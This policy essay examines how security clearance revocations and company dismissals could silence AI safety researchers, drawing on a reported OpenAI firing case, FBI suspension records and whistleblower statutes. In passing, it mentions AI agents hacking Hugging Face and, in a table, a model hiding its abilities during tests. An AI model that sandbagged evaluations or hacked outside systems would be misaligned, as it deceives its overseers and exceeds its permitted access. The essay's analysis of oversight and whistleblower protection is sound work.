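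Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read. He says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI had given him permission to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, while the two nonprofits investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wang had helped organize support for slowing AI development.

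On September 1 a news site published design details of OpenAI's new Astra model, and OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt. About a week later the company fired all three.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it denied that the firings were related to "safety concerns or speaking out".

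The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Korbak wrote that nobody told him what he had done wrong or gave him a reason in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its objection to Wang harder to understand.

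Some of the evidence favors OpenAI. A company has a real interest in hiding a valuable model design, and Anthropic excludes model designs from what its staff may share with METR. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he could say so. The three had feared that OpenAI might cut off outside evaluators, but it did not do so afterward. Later that month it announced that it had run a trial in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

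However, OpenAI dismissed three leading internal advocates of safety measures on the same day and has not publicly explained what each of them did. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he allows that OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying so little. Nobody outside the company has enough evidence to know whether it would have fired an employee who used Signal in the same way but had never objected to its model designs.

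The firings may have frightened people whatever OpenAI intended. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying this, but uncertainty about the rules would make anyone cautious. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organizations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

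### What state control would add

OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, but that did not stop Anthropic or a university from hiring them. Within about a week all three were describing their dismissals in public, and national news organizations were reporting what they wrote. If the government had revoked their clearances, and other frontier companies required clearances for similar work, the researchers could have been unable to work in much of their field.

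The government could also do more than a company can to keep researchers quiet. An employee who breaks a company's confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit, but one who publishes classified test results risks prison. If officials revoked a critic's clearance, her company could not overrule them, even if it wanted to keep her. The same officials could decide who was allowed to check her claims, because outside evaluators would need clearances to see classified models.

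In principle, a revocation would be fairer than what happened at OpenAI, because a contractor's employee normally gets written reasons and a hearing, while Korbak says he got nothing in writing. But a suspension comes without written reasons or a hearing, and it could last longer than the dispute about a model.

The effect would be greatest if one national project replaced the competing companies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) argues that a merger would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Google DeepMind has a commercial motive to point out a flaw in an OpenAI model, but a single project would have no Western rival with such a motive. Forethought also sees advantages in a single project, including less pressure to race and possibly better security. It tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably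 do more harm than good, but considers the question very uncertain.

A national project could be designed to protect dissent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes formal channels for disagreement, stronger whistleblower protections, and emergency pauses that technical staff could trigger. An expert board empowered by Congress could reject plans to train a new model. These protections would be valuable, and today's companies aren't required to provide all of them. But an engineer who loses access can't trigger a pause, and the board can't consider a concern that never reaches it. The protections would be much stronger if the officials running the project could not suspend the people who used them.

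### A hypothetical case: three suspensions before a release

Suppose an AI company has 4,000 employees and vets them in tiers. Most get a basic check, 600 who use unreleased models get a closer one, and 40 need government clearances. Twenty-eight of those 40 can move model weights, and the other 12 make up the safety team, which tests new models for dangerous abilities.

The company plans to release a model in 30 days. Its safety team has 12 members, each with time for six reviews, and two members must review each of 30 tests. If at least a third of the team objects to the release, the board must decide. Five members object. On the first day, the government suspends the clearances of three of the five, citing their contacts with an outside researcher.

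| | Before the suspensions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team members with access | 12 | 9 |
| Members who object to the release | 5 | 2 |
| Share of the team objecting | 42% | 22% |
| Reviews the team can finish (60 needed) | 72 | 54 |

The decision no longer goes to the board, and six reviews still haven't been done. The government has not revoked anyone's clearance or mentioned the model, and nobody left on the team has had to hide an opinion. If one of the two remaining objectors also became afraid and withdrew her objection, the share of objectors would fall to 11%.

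If officials had picked three of the 12 people at random, all three would have been objectors only about 4.5% of the time. That is suspicious, but it does not prove a bad motive. The people most worried about a model may also be the ones who talk most to outside safety researchers, so an honest investigation of those contacts could single out the same three. The company could protect itself by counting objections made before a suspension, or by postponing the release. It could not replace the three in time because new clearances take months.

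The result depends heavily on the size of the team. If 240 people had tested the model and 100 had objected, losing three objectors would have left 97 out of 237, still 41%. Limiting clearances to a few people means most staff don't risk losing one, but it gives an official more influence with each suspension. Forethought's report on coups makes a related point, recommending that enough people oversee military AI research for whistleblowers to reliably notice a plot.

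### People who refuse to build something

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, employees of AI companies signed a letter urging their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands over domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* notes that the signers were not asking the companies to stop working with the military. Suppose one signer holds a security clearance, and when her manager assigns her to work on a weapon that selects its own targets, she refuses and explains why.

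The government can fairly expect its staff to carry out lawful policies, for the same reasons of democratic accountability that it raised against Anthropic. It might also worry that someone with such strong objections would leak the plans. But her manager can address the first concern by giving her other work. She would then have no need-to-know for the weapon, so her access to it would end without any finding about her character. Her open refusal is also weak evidence that she would leak secrets, because someone who planned to sabotage the project would probably accept the assignment and say nothing.

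Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to "refuse or slow-roll" unlawful or anti-democratic orders. An official who refuses openly lets the government reconsider or find someone else, while one who slow-rolls pretends to comply. A government can reasonably withdraw the clearance of an engineer who secretly delays lawful work or alters a model. If the order is unlawful, she has a much better moral case for delay, but the adjudicator judging her conduct would probably work for the president who gave the order.

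Removing someone from a task she refuses to do is therefore a legitimate staffing decision. Revoking her clearance for an open refusal is usually a punishment, because it also bars her from other classified AI work that she would gladly do. It could also remove a safeguard against coups. Forethought's report on coups observes that plotters have traditionally needed soldiers to cooperate, and that autonomous weapons could end that dependence. The engineers who build and test those weapons might then be among the few people still able to refuse. Revoking the clearances of everyone who refuses a lawful assignment would remove the engineers most likely to refuse an unlawful one.

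## Whistleblower law and other limits on punitive revocation

The federal law against punitive clearance decisions protects people who report wrongdoing or danger, but not people who refuse an assignment. An engineer who declined to build an autonomous weapon could lose her clearance for that alone. If she had also told an inspector general that the weapon picked the wrong targets in tests, officials could not lawfully revoke her clearance for making that report. The statute gives her no right to sue, so she would have to enforce that rule through a complaint within the executive branch.

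### Directive 19 and section 3341(j)

In 1999 the Merit Systems Protection Board declined to review clearance revocations even when the employee called them reprisals for whistleblowing. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which prosecutes whistleblower cases, had been the only agency to argue for review, and it called the result a "loophole".

President Obama partly closed the loophole with Presidential Policy Directive 19, the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012). It forbids reprisals against intelligence employees, and anyone else eligible for classified information, who report waste, fraud or abuse. Aftergood (2012) explains in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* that Congress had failed to give intelligence staff the protection other civil servants had. In 2014 Congress passed a ban on retaliatory clearance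 decisions, now section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. A president can cancel the directive but needs Congress to repeal the statute.

The statute covers contractors' employees, so it would cover a researcher whose AI company does classified work for the government. Her report has to be lawful and has to go to an approved recipient, such as a supervisor, the head of the agency, an inspector general or, by set procedures, Congress. She must reasonably believe that it is evidence of one of the following:

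- a violation of a federal law, rule or regulation
- mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

The statute protects employees even if their reports turn out to be wrong. It also protects reports they make in the normal course of their duties, which matters for safety testers because finding dangers is their job.

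A complaint has four steps:

1. The employee appeals within the agency, normally within 90 days of the decision.
2. An inspector general gathers evidence, including testimony from the employee's witnesses, and normally has 180 days to report to the head of the agency.
3. The agency decides whether it broke the law. If it did, it must return the employee, as nearly as is practicable, to the position she would have held. It can award back pay and up to $300,000 in damages.
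4. An employee who loses has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence, who must tell the congressional intelligence committees about the ruling.

An employee who claims that her clearance was revoked in retaliation for a report needs to show only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the decision. The agency can still win by showing that it would have revoked the clearance anyway. In an ordinary whistleblower case, an agency must prove this defense by clear and convincing evidence. In a clearance case, it needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the defense is more likely true than not, and whoever decides the case must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat.

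Suppose a researcher reports a dangerous test result, an annoyed official asks for an investigation of her, and the investigators find that she failed to disclose a conference trip to Shanghai. She might prove that her report caused the investigation and still lose, because the agency can plausibly say that it takes undisclosed travel seriously.

The people who decide are also poorly placed to judge their own leaders, because the agency rules on its own conduct and the final appeal goes to a presidential appointee. In 2025 that appointee was Tulsi Gabbard, who published the list of 37, so anyone on it who claimed retaliation would have had to appeal to her. Directive 19 also lets an employee who has exhausted the internal channels ask for an outside panel, according to the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Presidential Policy Directive 19*, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

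Section 3341(j) is weakest when the president orders the revocation. It restricts "agency personnel", a phrase that does not obviously include the president, and it does not provide for courts to decide whether it does.

### Long suspensions and few complaints

An agency can delay the appeal process by suspending a clearance instead of revoking it. Under the statute, a clearance holder cannot appeal a suspension imposed for an investigation until it has lasted a year, and the agency head can extend that period by certifying that national security would otherwise face imminent harm. If a researcher appealed on the first possible day and the inspector general took the full 180 days, the agency head would receive the findings about 18 months after the suspension began.

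The Justice Department did not offer even this until 2024. That May, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* (2024) found that the department's policy gave employees no way to challenge a clearance suspension as retaliation, however long it lasted. At the FBI, where every job requires a Top Secret clearance, employees whose clearances were suspended were normally suspended without pay.

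Over five years, the FBI suspended 106 employees' clearances for six months or longer. These cases lasted an average of 527 days before a decision or the employee's departure, not counting any later request for reconsideration. One employee waited 15 months for the FBI to revoke his clearance and another four for the information behind the decision. The inspector general did not find that any official had misused the process to push someone into resigning, but he warned that one could, knowing that few people can go years without pay.

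Few people have used the complaint process. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) reports that the FBI revoked 243 clearances from 2018 through 2022. From 2018 through 2023, the inspector general closed four complaints from FBI whistleblowers alleging a retaliatory clearance decision, and none led to a remedy. In three, he concluded that the FBI would have acted anyway because the employees had committed offenses such as theft and disclosing classified information, and the fourth did not involve a clearance decision.

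Four cases are too few to show whether the process rejects valid complaints. Some employees probably never filed one, since the FBI's mandatory training on whistleblower rights did not mention this route. The bureau also told at least one person that the deadline was 30 days when the statute allows 90. Another employee filed under the separate procedure for demotions and other personnel actions, and the office handling the case dismissed the clearance claim because it had no authority to hear it.

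The Justice Department revised its policy in July 2024, and GAO found that the deadline now matched the statute. But the new policy still did not clearly require a remedy after a finding of retaliation. A security officer could also refuse to reinstate the clearance on national security grounds.

### The FBI agents

The best-known recent complaints about FBI suspensions came from conservatives. AP's *Security clearance is restored for ex-FBI employee who testified on politicization claims* describes a letter in which the FBI said Marcus Allen, an employee, had lost his clearance because of concerns about how his views on the January 6 attack affected his work. Allen told a House committee in 2023 that the FBI was retaliating against him. The bureau restored his clearance the next year, after 27 months, and said it had investigated the concerns and found them "sufficiently mitigated". He received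 back pay but had to resign under a settlement.

Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told Congress that keeping Allen on unpaid leave for more than two years had been "consistent with policy". The Washington Examiner's *DOJ inspector general criticizes FBI for suspending whistleblower over Jan. 6 questions* reports that he saw the case as a sign of "systemic issues".

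FBI agent Garret O'Boyle had complained to Congress about the bureau's January 6 investigations. His lawyers said the FBI suspended him on suspicion of leaking case information to Project Veritas, a conservative activist group. He denied the leak. Another agent, Steve Friend, said the FBI suspended him after he refused to join a SWAT team's arrest of a January 6 suspect. AP's *FBI agents who had accused bureau of politicization* (2025) reports that both returned to duty under settlements with the Trump administration. In *Statement by Garret O'Boyle* (2026), O'Boyle says he received 36 months of back pay.

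These settlements are weak evidence that the original suspensions were retaliatory. According to *FBI Whistleblower Settlements* (2025), a letter from the agents' lawyers at Empower Oversight, Trump's appointees had set up a group to look for political abuses under Biden, and its members helped negotiate the deals. The FBI can also have legitimate grounds to discipline an agent who refuses to take part in an arrest. Horowitz's findings on unpaid suspensions are better evidence of a problem because he published them while Biden was president, though he did not rule on any individual's claim.

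There is also evidence that investigators asked about politics. After an FBI employee entered a restricted area near the Capitol on January 6, security investigators prepared questions for his colleagues about whether he had voiced support for Trump or objected to the COVID-19 vaccine. In another case, they prepared questions about an employee's return to the Catholic Church. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Practices and Procedures* (2026) criticized these questions as too broad. The FBI's own review had found possibly irrelevant questions in 22 of 1,216 investigations (just under 2%), so the practice was probably uncommon.

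FBI staff on the other political side have since made similar complaints. In October 2026, nine former employees who had worked on the investigation of Trump's classified documents sued over their dismissals that February. According to CBS News' *9 fired FBI employees who worked on Trump documents case sue*, they allege that FBI director Kash Patel gave them no notice, hearing or appeal and relied only on "Article II", the part of the Constitution that sets out the president's powers. Section 3341(j) would not apply because these were dismissals, and a director who can fire people directly does not need to suspend their clearances first.

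Each party has mostly defended the whistleblowers whose claims suited it. Republicans championed Allen and the other agents, while Democrats dismissed the agents' testimony as an attempt to help Trump.

### Policy disagreement, public criticism and AI warnings

Section 3341(j) would not have helped most of the people who lost clearances after offending those in power. Oppenheimer and John Paton Davies gave unwelcome policy advice rather than evidence of lawbreaking. Chris Krebs and the signers of the laptop letter addressed the public, which is not an approved recipient of disclosures. Fiona Hill and Alexander Vindman come closer to qualifying because they testified to Congress, but the president himself ordered agencies to end their access.

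Whistleblower law excludes policy disagreement for a sensible reason. Advisers disagree with governments all the time, and if every rejected memo counted as whistleblowing, almost anyone facing revocation could claim retaliation. Excluding classified disclosures to the press is even easier to defend, because a published secret cannot be recovered. But neither reason explains why an official should be free to revoke the clearance of someone who gave honest advice or criticized a policy without revealing secrets.

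Many AI safety warnings fall close to the line between a report of danger and a disagreement about policy. In 2008, in a case about the dismissed chief of the U.S. Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely a harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be when deciding whether a danger was "substantial and specific". AI researchers often warn about harms that would be extremely serious but are uncertain and possibly years away. If inspectors general apply the same test to clearance cases, the results might look like this:

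| What the researcher reports | To whom | Would section 3341(j) protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gave testers working instructions for a nerve agent | The contracting agency's inspector general | Very likely |
| Officials skipped a test that a federal rule required | The inspector general | Very likely |
| A model seems to hide its abilities during tests | The inspector general | Uncertain; it would depend on how strong the evidence was and how soon people would use the model |
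| Developers should stop building models whose reasoning people cannot read | A government supervisor | Probably not, because this is mainly a disagreement about policy |
| A model gave testers working instructions for a nerve agent | A reporter or an unapproved outside evaluator | No |

A researcher can improve her chances by attaching a test record to her warning and describing a particular harm, but this works better for faults that have already appeared. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni objected to OpenAI's less readable model designs because they feared that evidence of misbehavior would become harder to find, so they could hardly have produced that evidence first.

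### Protection for AI company staff

Ordinary whistleblower laws have the same weakness in private companies. The 13 AI company employees who objected to confidentiality agreements in 2024 said whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

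California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars frontier model developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risks from lawful activities of the federal government, so a warning about a lawful military use of a model might not qualify.

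New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no comparable whistleblower section. Employees there would have to rely on the state's general labor law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan sponsors. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending in November.

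Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could fail to protect evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Whether the whistleblower section of California's law survived would depend on the final wording.

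None of these laws would stop the federal government from withdrawing a clearance. A state cannot tell a federal agency whom to trust with secrets. The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is to prohibit "employment discrimination", and an agency that suspends a company researcher's clearance is not her employer. If the company then took her off classified work, it would also have a good defense, because it could not lawfully keep her on it.

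The laws could still matter when a company prompts the revocation. Suppose a manager who resents a researcher's warning gives the government's security office a misleading account of her foreign contacts. The researcher could argue that this was itself retaliation by her employer, but she would have to prove the manager's motive, which is seldom easy. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

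### Requiring fewer clearances

The simplest way to limit punitive revocations in AI is to require clearances only for people who can copy or move model weights. In the earlier hypothetical, the government changed the outcome of a release decision by suspending three of 12 safety testers. Those testers could not move weights, so they would not have needed clearances under this rule. The government would have had to find another way to remove them.

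This would leave some secrets less well protected. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, allegedly targeted a conference room, not the model weights. Testers who study weapons may also learn things that would help someone build one. A company could reduce that risk by giving the most dangerous results to a few cleared specialists and telling the rest of the safety team only whether the model passed. But then most of the team could not check the specialists' work, and the specialists would face the same pressure the rule was supposed to remove.

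### Written reasons, individual findings and pay

Agencies could give suspended employees written reasons within, say, two weeks. Employees could then correct mistakes sooner, and officials would have to commit to an explanation before searching the file for a better one. The risk is greatest in a real espionage case, because the reasons could warn a suspect or reveal a source such as the Venona decryptions. An agency could delay the reasons in such cases if it gave them to an independent reviewer at once. Without that condition, officials would have an incentive to describe every case as espionage.

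A ban on group revocations would have fewer drawbacks. Officials would have to make a separate finding about each person. Neither Trump's March 2025 memorandum nor his order against SentinelOne's staff included such findings. The main objection is that an agency that knows there is a spy in a team of 20, but not who it is, may need to cut off all 20 that afternoon. The rule could allow a group suspension for a couple of weeks while investigators looked at each person. An official could still sign 37 separate letters with similar wording, but 37 false explanations are harder to write than one, and some would probably contradict each other.

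The main drawback of paying employees during suspension would be the expense. The FBI's 106 long suspensions add up to about 153 years of work. If each employee cost $150,000 a year, paying all of them would have cost roughly $23 million over five years. Some of that money would go to people who had betrayed secrets. But paying suspended employees would not give them access to classified information, and it would give agencies more reason to finish their investigations.

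Horowitz told Congress that agencies can find other positions for suspended employees, according to The Washington Times (2024). The FBI replied to his office's 2024 memorandum that alternatives would be hard to identify. That is understandable, since every FBI job needs a clearance and a suspended employee who stays in the building might overhear secrets. An AI company has much more unclassified work, so a suspended researcher could keep her income, but she would still be excluded from the decision she had objected to.

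### Who should decide

An adjudicator outside the political chain of command would make it harder for an agency head to order a revocation. The FBI already has a partial version of this, in which the head of its Security Division makes clearance decisions and the bureau's higher leaders have no formal role. But the division's investigators wrote the questions about Trump and the Catholic Church, so keeping politicians out does not remove prejudice among investigators. The inspector general recommended special training, closer supervision and an extra approval before investigators open a case likely to involve protected speech.

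Independent adjudication also carries a security risk. If an adjudicator wrongly clears a spy, voters cannot remove the adjudicator, and a president may have little chance to correct the mistake. A president could keep the power to overrule the adjudicator but be required to do so in writing and explain why to the congressional intelligence committees. That would preserve control in an emergency and make a personal grudge harder to hide. A president might still reject the limit, since the executive claims constitutional control over secrets.

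A cleared appeal panel could examine both the security risk and the motive for the revocation, which judges have been reluctant to do. It could include a retired judge, a counterintelligence officer and, in AI cases, someone able to understand a dispute about a model. The government could show the panel secret evidence that the researcher may not see. However, a few more people would know each secret, and the panel might restore access to someone who later misused it. If the panel found both retaliation and a serious risk, it could reduce that danger by awarding damages without restoring access.

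To be useful in AI disputes, the panel would need power to issue binding decisions within weeks. Section 3341(j) already provides for investigations and appeals, but a researcher may have to wait a year before she can begin that process. *Lee v. Garland* leaves Congress free to create a faster panel by statute.

### A protected route to Congress

Section 3341(j) does not authorize agencies to act against an employee's clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure to Congress. But giving Congress classified information lawfully is complicated. Intelligence employees who use the formal procedure must generally go first to an inspector general, and the agency head then forwards the complaint to Congress. The procedure concerns intelligence activities, so it may not fit a dispute about safety tests at an AI company.

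Congress could name a few cleared committee staff members who understand AI, let researchers give them test results directly, and forbid agencies from suspending a researcher's clearance for doing so. Legislators could then question the company before a release, which an inspector general conducting a 180-day investigation usually could not do.

Security would be weaker because more people would handle the results, and some legislators might leak them for political advantage. A spy working as a researcher could also use a complaint to Congress as cover. An agency should therefore be able to suspend a researcher who complains if it has separate evidence against her, as long as someone outside the agency promptly checks that evidence. Even then, a committee controlled by the president's party might not act on her warning.

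### Leaving the decision to employers

The government could also let AI companies vet their own staff and limit itself to sharing intelligence about possible spies. A researcher rejected by one company could still work for another. Because her employer would be making the decision, SB 53 could apply, as could the federal bill if Congress passed it. These laws help a researcher most when officials cannot remove her themselves.

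In return, the country would depend on companies that have commercial reasons to move quickly and lack access to most of what intelligence agencies know. Employers can also punish dissent without the government's help, as OpenAI may have done when it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

The arrangement would also fail if companies treated the government's advice as an order. A company that depends on federal contracts might remove anyone an official called a risk, without asking for evidence. The researcher could then struggle to hold anyone responsible, since the company would say it had relied on the government and the government would say the company had decided. To prevent this, the law could require officials to put each recommendation in writing, let a cleared reviewer examine the evidence, and forbid agencies to penalize a company that rejects the advice. Some companies would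 then keep a person the government rightly distrusted.
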